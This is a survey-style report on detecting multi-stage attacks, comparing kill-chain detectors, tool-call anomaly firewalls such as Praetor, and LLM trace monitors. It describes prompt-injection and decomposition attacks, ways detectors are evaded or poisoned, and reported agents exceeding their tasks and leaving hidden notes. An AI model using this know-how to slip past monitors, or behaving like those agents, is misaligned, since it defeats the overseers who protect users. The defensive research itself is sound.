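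RapSheet finds the earliest alert in a chain of connected events and collects all the later alerts that descend from it. It sorts them by time and looks for the longest series that follows the order of ATT&CK's tactics, skipping any alerts that don't fit. The group's score is the product of the alert scores in that series. Each alert's score is twice its severity plus the likelihood that such an attack succeeds. Severity and likelihood are both rated from 1 to 5, so an alert can score at most 15.

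Suppose a group contains three alerts, each with a score of 9, for running code, exploring the network and moving to another machine. If they arrive in that order, they follow the order of ATT&CK's tactics, and the group scores 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If they arrive in reverse order, the longest series that fits has only one alert, and the group scores 9.

In the test, RapSheet sorted the 58,096 alerts into 681 groups, five of which were real attacks. A threshold low enough to keep all five removed 97.8% of the false groups, leaving an analyst about 20 groups to read. When the researchers ignored order and multiplied the scores of all the different alerts in a group, ranking quality fell from 0.99 to 0.79 on a common measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

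These are good results from computers that people were using for real work. But the test included only five attacks, and three were variations of the same one. Hassan and colleagues also set the threshold after they knew which groups were real.

RapSheet also addresses the risk that evidence of an early stage will be gone before a later one occurs. Symantec's product kept about a week of records on each computer by default, while intruders may stay for months. RapSheet regularly deletes records that can't link any existing or future alerts, which made the graphs 63% smaller on average. The method assumes that the product raised an alert at every important step. If the product missed one, RapSheet may delete the only records that connected the stages of the attack.

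### Guessing the stage from the network

Both systems need detailed records from every computer. Wilkens, Ortmann and colleagues use only alerts from network traffic in *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021). They turn the "unified kill chain", a later model with 18 stages, into a state machine, a map of the conditions an attack can be in and the steps between them. An intruder may skip or repeat many of the steps, but some have a fixed order. For example, malware has to arrive before it can contact its operator.

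The system works out the possible stages of an alert from the direction of the traffic. A connection from the internet into the company could be reconnaissance or delivery. A connection from the company to the internet could be a malware download, command and control, or data theft. A connection between two internal machines could be a scan or lateral movement. The system links two alerts if their stages can follow each other, the earlier alert ends before the later one begins, and the addresses fit. For example, if an alert suggests that a machine received malware, the next alert might involve the same machine contacting the internet.

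Wilkens and colleagues tested the system on ten days of recorded traffic from a network with 450 target machines. Their more sensitive setup produced 446,458 alerts. An existing clustering method reduced these to 50,478, and the state machine turned those into 700 possible attack scenarios. The recording contained some separate attacks but no multi-stage campaign, so the researchers counted all 700 as false. A setup with fewer detection rules produced 12,735 alerts and 642 scenarios, or about 64 a day. (The paper gives 34.2, apparently by mistake.)

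They then added a campaign of five steps to the traffic: an exploit, a malware download, C2 traffic, a move to a server and the theft of a database. Only 13 of the 446,407 alerts in this version came from the campaign. The system produced 686 scenarios, one of which linked four of the five steps. The C2 traffic was missing because it had never set off an alert.

So the system cut the volume by more than 99.8%, but an analyst would still have had to find one real scenario among 686.

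RapSheet produced far fewer false cases, but it also monitored far fewer computers. Its 40 million events, at an average of 400,000 per machine per day, amount to about 100 machine-days, so it produced roughly 0.15 false cases per machine per day. Wilkens and colleagues' 685 false scenarios over 4,500 machine-days give almost the same rate. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks were different, but at that rate a company with 5,000 computers would have about 750 false cases a day.

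### Attacks that skip or reorder stages

*Taking Security Strategy to the Next Level*, from the IT professional association ISACA, repeats a common criticism of the kill chain, that attackers may skip steps or combine several into one. This is a problem for anyone who treats the seven phases as a checklist, but less of one for HOLMES, which does not penalise a missing stage and found at most six stages in any of its test attacks.

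RapSheet is more exposed to changes in the order of stages because it gives higher scores to alerts that follow the expected order. Hassan and colleagues argue that intruders have limited freedom to change that order. They must gain extra permissions before opening files of stored passwords, and they must find other machines before moving to them. Unrelated actions in between make no difference, because RapSheet skips alerts that don't fit the order.

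The reply is only partly convincing. An intruder who already knows the network doesn't need to explore it. Wilkens and colleagues designed a test campaign in which the attackers went straight to the right server, and they made exploration optional in their state machine for the same reason. An intruder who arrives with a stolen administrator password may not need extra permissions either. Skipping stages leaves less evidence, so an attack with only one or two visible stages would probably score low in HOLMES and RapSheet even if it did serious damage.

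### Legitimate work that looks like an attack

HOLMES's live false alarms came from system administrators who logged in remotely from addresses that weren't on the trusted list. HOLMES treated each connection as a possible initial compromise and counted everything the administrator then did in the session towards the score. Administrators routinely open shells, use elevated permissions, read sensitive files and delete temporary ones, so some sessions passed the threshold.

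Milajerdi and colleagues suggest that HOLMES should stop treating activity as untrusted when it comes through a service that checks passwords. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also hide an intruder with a stolen password. Lockheed Martin "almost missed" such an intruder in 2011, according to its director of cybersecurity, quoted in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The intruder was using valid credentials, and staff at first thought it was a new colleague.

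AI agents make this problem worse because so much of their normal work resembles an administrator's. Suppose that an agent downloads a document from an unfamiliar site, opens a shell, checks the computer's name and deletes the download when it has finished. Under HOLMES's published rules, these steps could count as a low-severity initial compromise, a medium-severity foothold, high-severity reconnaissance and a medium-severity clean-up. The score would be

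2^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 8^1.4 × 6^1.7 ≈ 7,100,

more than five times the live threshold.

HOLMES could learn from harmless runs to ignore this pattern. It would then also ignore a hijacked agent that did the same things, unless that agent moved more data than usual. But an agent can do a lot of damage with very little data, for example by sending a single password to the wrong place.

### Dependence on hand-written rules

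A stage-based system can combine only the signs that its rules detect. Hassan and colleagues used 67 rules and argue that HOLMES's 16 are too few to cover all of ATT&CK's tactics. They expect HOLMES to miss more attacks than a commercial product but raise fewer false alarms, which makes the published results hard to compare.

Milajerdi and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that their rules describe general behaviour, such as running a file that came from an untrusted address. Such a rule still detects an intruder who renames the file or uses different malware. The rules therefore stay useful for longer than a list of known malware, but somebody still has to think of the behaviour in advance.

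The test by Wilkens and colleagues shows how much can depend on this choice. In the setup with fewer detection rules, the system recovered three of the five steps, and all three alerts came from rules the researchers had written for this kind of organisation. They say they didn't tailor the rules to the exact steps of the attack, but they designed both the rules and the attack, and a company would not normally know so much about what to expect.

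Somebody also has to maintain the rules. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic into "stealth" and "defense impairment". The maintainers of a system like RapSheet, which depends on the order of tactics, would have to reassign the affected rules and decide where the new tactics belong in the sequence.

### Stage models for agents

MITRE's October 2026 update to ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government infrastructure. These entries give investigators a common vocabulary for such attacks. ATT&CK also offers advice on detection, but defenders still have to turn it into a working detector and measure how often that detector is right.

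Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts also used ATT&CK only to classify known cases. Its finding about how the espionage group chained techniques supports the idea behind HOLMES and RapSheet, but the study didn't test whether a detector could recognise such chaining among ordinary accounts. ChainWatch is closer to a detector for agents but has no measured results. HOLMES, RapSheet and the state machine have measured results only for attacks on conventional computers and networks.

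The stages would fit some kinds of agent campaign better than others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved much like human intruders, so a detector for conventional attacks could have found several stages in the company's records, provided it could link them.

Prompt injection fits the model less neatly. In the GitHub case described earlier, the malicious issue was the delivery, the agent reading and obeying it was the exploitation, and the leak of private code was the objective. The attacker didn't have to install a backdoor or set up C2. The operating system's records are too coarse to show such a leak, so a detector would need rules for the content of tool calls and results.

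The kill chain helps least when a user misuses access they already have. In the patent example, the user didn't need to break in, so there were no earlier stages to detect. A stage-based detector would have only the deletions as evidence, which is weak because people delete files every day.

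## Comparing a run with an agent's normal sequences of tool calls

Stage-based detectors need somebody to describe what an attack looks like. *Anomaly detection* instead learns how a system normally behaves and flags anything that departs from it. This requires no examples of attacks, but it doesn't show whether the unusual behavior is harmful.

Many anomaly detectors look at the order of events, which contains information that the separate events lack. For example, an agent normally looks up a customer's order before refunding it. If it issues the refund first and looks up the order afterwards, it has made the same two calls, but the reversed order probably warrants investigation.

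### Short sequences of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) applied this idea to ordinary programs. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to do things like open a file. The researchers recorded a program's system calls during normal use and noted which calls came after each call, and how many positions later.

"A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" gives an example of a normal run with eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (Mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit looks up a resource limit.) Suppose a new run is identical except that its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". A list of permitted calls would not flag the new run, because "open" also appears in the normal one. But a detector that compares each call with the next three would find four pairs that never occurred at the same distance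 in the normal run, such as one "open" directly after another. The detector checks 18 pairs in a run of eight calls, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

In the main test, the researchers sent 112 varied messages through sendmail, a common email program. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs, and almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Forrest and colleagues attribute this regularity to the program's fixed code, which makes each system call at a fixed place.

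With sequences of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A harmless fault, a forwarding loop between two accounts, had a rate of 1.8%, so it looked more unusual than the attack with the lowest rate. The test didn't measure false alarms on ordinary new mail, because the researchers added any mismatch from a normal message to the database.

They expected to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account, because the programs would still behave normally. A user who misuses an agent they are allowed to run poses a similar problem.

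Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built the method into the Linux kernel and made it slow down unusual behaviour, so a brief false alarm would delay a program without ending it. Decades of similar research followed, but *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) points out that the standard datasets from that work contain no agent sessions.

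### Turning harmless runs into an automaton

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, adapts the method to agents. Dang's firewall, Praetor, checks each tool call before it runs. It uses an automaton, which is a map of the states a run can be in and the permitted moves between them. Praetor builds the map in advance:

1. **Collect harmless runs.** They must come from the agent that Praetor will protect. Dang used 400 for the customer-service agent and kept another 100 for testing.
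2. **Define the states.** A state consists of the latest tool and up to three tools before it. An email sent after a refund is therefore a different state from an email sent without one.
3. **Record the transitions.** If one state followed another in any harmless run, Praetor permits that move.
4. **Set bounds on the arguments.** For a number, Praetor permits the range seen in training, widened by 5% at each end. For a category, it permits only the values it has seen. It converts free text into numbers that represent its meaning and accepts new text that is close enough to the examples. Sensitive values such as file paths have to match an example exactly.
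5. **Remove rare states.** By default, Praetor drops a state if the harmless runs contain fewer than three moves out of it. (Taken literally, this would delete the last step of every workflow, because nothing follows it. The working program presumably handles endings differently.)

During a run, Praetor tracks the current state. It allows a tool call only if the map has a move for that tool from that state and the arguments are within bounds. Otherwise, Praetor blocks and logs the call and stays in the same state, so the agent can try something else.

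### A small example

Suppose a customer-service agent has five tools, and every training run took one of two routes:

- read ticket → look up order → issue refund → send email → close ticket
- read ticket → look up order → send email → close ticket

The refunds in training ranged from $10 to $200, so the permitted range is $9.50 to $210. The resulting map is short:

| Latest call | Permitted next call |
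|---|---|
| None | Read ticket |
| Read ticket | Look up order |
| Look up order | Issue refund of $9.50 to $210, or send email |
| Issue refund | Send email |
| Send email | Close ticket |

In one run, the agent reads a ticket, looks up the order, refunds $45, emails the customer and closes the ticket. Every step is on the map of the agent's normal tool-call sequences, so Praetor permits the whole run.

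In another, the ticket contains a hidden instruction to refund $45 immediately. The agent reads the ticket and tries to issue the refund, but Praetor blocks the call because no training run went straight from a ticket to a refund. A filter that checked only the refund call would have allowed it, because the agent is permitted to use the refund tool and $45 is a normal amount.

Suppose a dishonest customer claims that a $150 order never arrived. The agent looks up the order and refunds it, and the firewall permits every step. Dang uses the term "within-profile exploit" for an attack that follows the agent's normal sequences of tool calls.

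### Results on Agent Security Bench

Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated agents and attacks. Each scenario included 1,000 attempts for each of five kinds of attack. Three scenarios had structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The scanner in the middle column tracks how often events happen but not their order.

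| Scenarios | No firewall | Stateless scanner | Praetor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three structured workflows | 79.0 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| The same three, multi-step data theft only | 89.5 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Travel planner | – | – | 8.6 |
| Research agent | – | – | 12.6 |
| Average of all five | – | – | 5.6 |

About two-thirds of Praetor's advantage over the scanner comes from multi-step data theft, where one would expect the order of tool calls to help. On the simplest attacks, which put the malicious instruction directly in the prompt, each let through 2%. Together, they let through 0.8% of all attacks.

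Praetor seems to disrupt harmless tasks little and add little delay. It caused 2 of 100 harmless tasks to fail, although with so few tasks the true rate could be between 0.2% and 7%. It added a median of 2.2 milliseconds per call, compared with 8.2 for the scanner. Dang gives no failure rate for the travel planner or the research agent, where blocked work is probably a bigger problem.

These results may overstate how well the firewall works. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) note in their audit of eleven evaluations, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, that the harmless runs came from a different collection, ToolBench. Praetor blocks whatever is unfamiliar, so it might have blocked harmless tasks from Agent Security Bench too. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of the multi-step attempts failed simply because they ended with a tool that wasn't on the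 map, so a plain list of permitted tools would have stopped them. The share was 15% for operating-system automation and 28% for database administration.

The choice of three earlier tools may also be fitted too closely to the test. In a separate test of attacks that depend on order, all of them succeeded when the states included only one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none with three. But those attacks began with exactly three harmless calls, so stopping attacks with a longer harmless opening might require including more earlier tools. The share of harmless tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four earlier tools and 7.1% with five.

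Of the eleven evaluations in the audit, only Dang's tested attackers who adapt to the defence. With 100 tries per target, a simulated attacker worked out most of the permitted moves but succeeded only 1.2% of the time, because the bounds on arguments still blocked the harmful values. However, when Dang replaced words in malicious text with synonyms, 18% of the variants passed those bounds. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments cut this to 0.4%, but this protection depends on somebody keeping the list of sensitive arguments complete.

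### Two other detectors

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from harmless runs, but allows for steps whose order doesn't matter. In its clinic example, an agent reads a patient's symptoms and recommends departments. If some runs consult orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, TraceAegis accepts either order. A language model then summarises when each step is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis can therefore flag a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the agent called its tools in a familiar order.

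*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) tracks where each tool-call argument came from, such as the user's request or a stranger's email. It learns from successful attacks as well as harmless runs, so it isn't purely an anomaly detector. It passes unclear cases, about 3% of actions, to a language model that compares the action with the user's request.

| System | Tested on | Attacks or abnormal runs missed | Harmless runs flagged or blocked |
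|---|---|---:|---:|
| Praetor | Three structured workflows | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| TraceAegis | Clinic | 3.7% | about 3% |
| TraceAegis | Procurement | 6.7% | about 7% |
| Agent-Sentry | Seven agents | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the tasks and attacks differ, and Praetor's first figure counts attempts that might have failed without any firewall. The TraceAegis rows use DeepSeek-V3, the best of five language models on the clinic task. The published precision and recall for the weakest, Gemma-3-27B, imply that TraceAegis flagged about 36% of harmless clinic runs. With a weaker model, TraceAegis could therefore be a much worse detector than the headline results suggest.

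Liu and colleagues also ran TraceAegis during a company's internal attack exercise, where it caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences from an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The exercise is closer to real use than a benchmark, but the agent followed the same five stages every time. Liu and colleagues also give no figure for false alarms on the agent's ordinary work.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a learned detector that does worse. It was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and had a false-positive rate of 66.7%.

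### Fixed workflows and open-ended work

Sendmail was predictable because its code was fixed. But a language model chooses each of an agent's steps, so any regularity has to come from the task and the tools. A clinic agent that always reads symptoms before recommending a department has a stable pattern, whereas a research agent may search, read, write a script, hit an error and then try something nobody has seen it do before.

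Praetor's results fit this distinction. Attacks succeeded about four times as often against the travel planner as against the structured workflows, and almost six times as often against the research agent. Dang attributes this to varied behaviour making the map more permissive. The published map sizes only partly support this explanation, because the average number of moves per state is barely higher for the research agent (1,650 moves over 1,120 states, or 1.5) than for the customer-service agent (620 over 450, or 1.4). Looser limits on tool-call arguments could matter as much as the extra routes.

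Agent-Sentry shows a similar but smaller decline. It did worst on the GitHub and shopping agents, where it allowed 92–94% of harmless runs and blocked 90–96% of attacks. These agents often legitimately use values from text written by strangers, such as bug reports, and injected values appear in the same kind of text.

Some evidence suggests that open-ended agents are more regular than they look. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built automata for twelve datasets, including some from coding and web-browsing agents. Knowing the previous activity reduced uncertainty about the next one by 51–68%, so the order isn't random even in open-ended work. The automata had only 7 to 43 states each, but their small size is little evidence of regularity, because the method always creates one state per type of activity, plus a starting state.

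The activities were broad categories, though, and the researchers used them to predict whether an agent would fail its task, not whether somebody was misusing it. If a coding agent does most of its work through one tool that runs commands, a map of tool names will show running the tests and uploading the source code to a stranger as the same move. But if the map distinguishes every command, harmless runs will keep making moves that aren't on it.

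Even a very common sequence of tool calls can be either harmless or harmful. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines agents that store facts and use them later. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails it to the team performs the same operations as one that recalls a secret and emails it to an attacker. The recipient distinguishes the two cases, but the detector in that study ignored recipients, so it raised false alarms whenever harmless work involved recalling something and then sending a message. How often that happened depended on the model.

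This seems to conflict with Cho and colleagues' finding that one automaton fitted all four language models they tried on a set of customer-service tasks. But they tested whether each move was possible, while false alarms depend on how often a particular sequence occurs. A company that switches to a new model might therefore be able to keep its automaton but still have to recheck its false-alarm rate.

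New tools are harder for these detectors to handle. Abbasi and colleagues trained a sequence detector on labelled harmless and hijacked runs, then hid the tools' names during testing. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% with every name visible to 73.7% with every name hidden. A second version, trained with some names hidden at random, had a false-positive rate between 5% and 7%, but it still became worse at telling hijacked runs from harmless ones.

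### Incomplete or contaminated training runs

If the training runs are incomplete, the detector flags legitimate work. If an agent takes a certain harmless route in one run out of 200, that route would appear about twice in 400 training runs, with a 68% chance of appearing fewer than three times. With a minimum of three, Praetor would probably block a route that appeared fewer than three times. In 5,000 runs, the route would appear about 25 times. Dang found that 5,000 runs cut the share of failed tasks from 2.0% to 0.2%, while attack success stayed low at 2.6%.

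More past data doesn't help when the agent changes. After Dang replaced 20% of the tools, 24% of harmless tasks failed. Adding 350 new sequences that a person had approved reduced this to 3.8%. The approvals would take an analyst an estimated 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence, which is little time to decide whether a series of ordinary-looking calls is harmful as a whole.

If the training runs contain an attack, the detector learns to permit it. Dang assumes that the runs are clean and leaves deliberate contamination out of scope, so its effect hasn't been measured. The published rules suggest that a small amount could be enough. In the customer-service example, a single fraudulent refund of $5,000 among the training runs would raise the limit to $5,250 for every later run on that route. Removing rare states wouldn't help, because the route is common.

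Dang recommends collecting the runs in an isolated environment with invented requests, which keeps attackers out but may miss things that real customers ask for. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), who studied sendmail in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour from both artificial tests and live use.

The data used to define normal behavior can be contaminated without an attacker. OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another in the company's package store since May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A detector trained on the June runs might have treated these notes as normal.

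## Having a language model judge the whole trace

A language model can judge a run without rules for attack stages or a collection of harmless runs to compare it with. It can also consider details such as an email's recipient, which may be all that distinguishes a harmful sequence of tool calls from a harmless one. A basic monitor uses a short prompt to have a model read the trace so far and rate how malicious the trace looks from 1 to 10. The monitor flags the trace at the first message where the score reaches a threshold chosen by the defender.

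### Design choices

A monitor can read the latest message alone, the user's requests, the agent's tool calls, or the whole trace so far. A monitor that reads only the requests misses prompt injections, and one that reads only the tool calls misses the agent's written reasoning, where OpenAI's agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models evade action-only monitors more often than earlier models did.

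Giving the monitor the whole trace can cause a different problem, because some models read long traces badly. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a test of seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. A company therefore has to test its monitor on traces as long as those the monitor will read in practice.

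The defender also decides how often the monitor runs. It could run after every message, only when the agent acts, only before risky calls (as OpenAI's auto-review does), or once when the run is over. A monitor that waits until the end has the most evidence but can't stop anything. Running often takes a lot of compute if the monitor starts again from the beginning each time. For a trace of 72 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the trace after every new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 messages, more than 36 times as much text as if it read each message once.

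A monitor can carry evidence forward by rereading the trace or by keeping a shorter record, such as a set of quotations or a running summary. The shorter record takes less compute to read, but it contains only what seemed important when the monitor wrote it.

The remaining choice is whether the monitor rates the content of the conversation or the agent's actions. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, and the agent reads the email, ignores the instruction and writes the summary the user wanted. A monitor that rates content gives a high score because the conversation contains a malicious instruction, while a monitor that rates actions gives a low score because writing a summary is harmless. This choice mattered most in the largest comparison so far, even though the two prompts may differ by only a sentence or two.

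### A small monitor that follows the user's requests

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks, including agent jobs, image requests and questions. Each task comes with a version split into harmless-looking subtasks. Attacks using the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

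Chen and colleagues call guarding against these attacks "surprisingly easy". Their defence is a separate model that reads the user's requests so far. After each new request, it estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal and stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. A small model with a carefully written prompt achieved a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than both the reasoning model o3-mini and Llama Guard 4, a model trained to classify unsafe text, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

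That conclusion depends partly on how the study counts successes. According to Pramod and colleagues, a flag counts as a success if it comes at or before the subtask that makes the harmful goal achievable. A flag on the first subtask earns full credit, even if the user has only asked for a company's web address. A monitor that stopped every conversation immediately would have a perfect defence rate, so the 93% means little without a false-positive rate.

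Pramod and colleagues later ran the study's prompts on full agent traces and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. The open-weight model Gemma 4 still flagged 94% of the harmful traces when given the plainest prompt.

The prompts with worked examples did much worse in the same test. Each of the four gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless traces, so no threshold could bring false alarms within the limit. With a different monitor model, Qwen3.6, two of the four were usable. In the original study, worked examples helped small models beat reasoning models, so a prompt that suits one model may need replacing when the defender switches models.

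### Why unrelated tasks did less damage the second time

The same group's earlier workshop paper, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, reached much more pessimistic conclusions. Ordinary models used as monitors were at most 86% accurate on its 50 tasks, and accuracy fell drastically when the researchers mixed unrelated harmless subtasks into the sequence. Neither simple prompt changes nor combining several monitors reliably helped, and more capable models weren't necessarily better monitors. The later study tested mixing in harmless subtasks on a large scale, along with automated attempts to find weaknesses, and reports that its monitors were robust to both.

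The obvious difference is the monitor, since the workshop paper used models mostly as they came, while the later study put a lot of effort into prompts. Judging after every request probably also helps. If the monitor stops the conversation at the fifth request, it doesn't matter how many harmless requests the user planned to add later. A monitor that gives a single verdict on a long mixed list has to pick out the requests that serve the harmful goal from all the others.

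The Oxford tests suggest that careful prompting isn't the whole explanation. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with a probability of one half. Recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points for every monitor that met the false-alarm limit, including those with very plain prompts. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant material. But the test was fairly easy, since no gap received more than one harmless request. The padding also made the harmful traces longer than the harmless ones they were compared with, which gave the monitors more chances to reach the threshold.

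### How the Oxford benchmark works

Pramod and colleagues wanted to compare monitors on decomposition attacks and prompt injections together, and to measure when a monitor raises the alarm as well as whether it does. Their benchmark has about 6,200 traces:

| Kind of trace | Number |
|---|---:|
| Decomposition attacks and ordinary multi-step tasks | 1,165 |
| Decomposition attacks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
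| Decomposition attacks that the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Prompt injections that the agent obeys or ignores | 2,828 |

The decomposition traces start from user requests in DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4 wrote everything else, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, so no tool ever ran. The injection traces start with recorded runs from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, up to the point where the agent received the malicious instruction. Gemma then wrote continuations in which the agent either obeyed or ignored the instruction.

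To measure timing, the researchers define a *harm window* for each harmful trace. It opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to doing something harmful in itself. It closes at X, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. If t* is the first message that the monitor flags, the monitor gets credit when

E ≤ t* ≤ X.

For example, the phishing trace from the start of this report has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, and its window runs from message 25 to message 68.

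| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Says it will look up the company's employee portal | Too early |
| 14 | Writes the phishing email as a document | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff | In time |
| 67 | Commits to mailing out the stolen data | In time |
| 68 | Makes the tool calls that do so | In time |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

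At message 1, the agent has done only what a new employee might do, and by message 71 the data is gone. Of the flags that earn credit, one at message 25 is the most useful because it could still prevent the phishing emails from going out. A flag at message 67 could save only the financial data, but the metric gives both flags the same credit.

This window is unusually wide for decomposition attacks. Its median is 10 messages, compared with 2 for injections, where the agent typically writes that it will follow the instruction and then does so.

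### What the monitors caught

The researchers compared 17 configurations: 14 prompted monitors and 3 that use models trained as safety classifiers. Their main measure is AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful trace a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the prompted monitors, all using Gemma 4. The recall and timing figures come from thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless traces.

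| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Decomposition attacks** | | | |
| Latest message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far; the content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far; the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Selected quotations; the agent's conduct | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
| **Prompt injections** | | | |
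| Latest message; the agent's action | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Everything so far; the content | 0.52 | – | – |
| Everything so far; the agent's action | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Selected quotations; the agent's conduct | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor in the last row of each group makes two model calls. The first copies at least five passages from the trace that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. The second uses only those passages and the first user message to produce the score.

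Judging the content works very well for decomposition attacks but hardly better than guessing for injections. Every injection trace contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it. The content monitor gave 63% of those harmless traces the top score, which leaves no usable threshold for separating them from successful attacks. The monitor is right that someone tried to attack the agent, but its score doesn't show whether the attack worked. Prompting it to judge the agent's latest action instead raised AUC on injections from 0.52 to 0.99 and lowered AUC on decomposition attacks by less than 0.01.

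The safety classifiers had a milder version of the same problem. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on decomposition attacks and 0.80 on injections, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.90 and 0.63. Both classifiers look for categories of dangerous content, none of which covers an agent that takes orders from someone other than its user.

The monitor in the first row of the table scores 0.90, which is surprisingly high because it reads only one message at a time. If every step of these attacks looked harmless, it should do little better than chance. Many of the traces evidently contain steps that look bad without any context, such as the phishing email. Pramod and colleagues found that reading the whole trace improved the score for all nine models they tested both ways, but only by 0.03 to 0.09. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about attacks with a few visibly harmful steps than about the patent example.

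### Flags that come too soon

The monitors catch most decomposition attacks, but they seldom flag them inside the window. Nearly all the other flags come before the agent has committed to anything harmful, and very few come late.

Only 17% of the content monitor's first flags fall inside the window, partly because the monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's. It often flags a harmful request one message before the agent agrees to it. The window always opens with a message from the agent, so such a flag comes too early to count. Counting only the scores on the agent's messages raises the share to 41%.

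Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for somebody's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the monitor was right and the label was late. Only one was unjustified. Many defenders would be glad of an alarm at message 14 of the phishing trace, when the email exists but nobody has received it. The timing scores understate the monitors' usefulness to a defender who wants a warning and can investigate it. They are a fairer measure for one who wants to block the agent automatically, because a company might legitimately draft a fake phishing email, for example to train its staff.

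The published timing scores are also optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each monitor its best timing on the test traces, which a defender can't do. They then ran the test 500 times with thresholds set in advance on a separate sample of harmless traces. On average, the quotation monitor's first flag landed in the window 36% of the time, down from 50%, and the whole-trace action monitor's rate fell from 43% to 26%. The monitor that reads only the latest message hardly changed, at 33%, which put it ahead of the whole-trace action monitor on timing, though its overall recall was still much lower.

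### When the agent refuses

In 1,644 traces, the agent goes along with part of a decomposition attack and then refuses to continue. If it refuses at the first harmful step, it has done nothing harmful, so the benchmark counts any flag as a false alarm. The whole-trace action monitor flagged 47% of these traces, always because of something before the refusal. The content monitor flagged 95% and gave the refusal itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10. Apparently, when the agent explains that it is refusing because the request looks like part of a fraud, the content monitor treats that explanation as confirmation of fraud.

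Whether these are mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. Interrupting the run is pointless because there is nothing left to block. But a provider that wants to find people who misuse its service would presumably want to know about a user who spent ten messages setting up a phishing campaign, whether or not the agent helped with the last part. The content monitor's answer is more useful for that purpose. A provider could reasonably run both monitors.

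### Small models and longer reasoning

A monitor that runs after every message has to use little compute, and the Oxford results partly support the claim that small models are good enough. On decomposition attacks, both whole-trace monitors had an AUC of at least 0.90 even with Qwen3.5 2B, which is small enough to run on a phone. Injections were harder to detect, and the action monitor's first flag fell in the window 94% of the time with the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 but only 26% with the 2-billion-parameter version.

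Asking the monitor to reason step by step before it answers is a less promising use of money. Pramod and colleagues tried this with four of the prompts from the sequential-monitor study. Gemma 4 produced 49 to 80 times as much text, and its AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04. Qwen3.6 produced 38 to 113 times as much text and did slightly worse on every prompt.

### How far to trust simulated traces

Gemma made up all the tool results in the decomposition traces, so the agent's actions can succeed very easily. In the phishing trace, the portal accepts the stolen login and employees send back their passwords. Real runs have more dead ends and error messages, which might make the harmful thread harder for a monitor to follow.

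Gemma also had access to the harmful goal while writing the traces, so they could contain clues that real traces wouldn't. To check, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful traces without showing Gemma the goal, and the monitor's AUC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests that showing Gemma the goal did not make the traces much easier to detect, though they could contain other clues.

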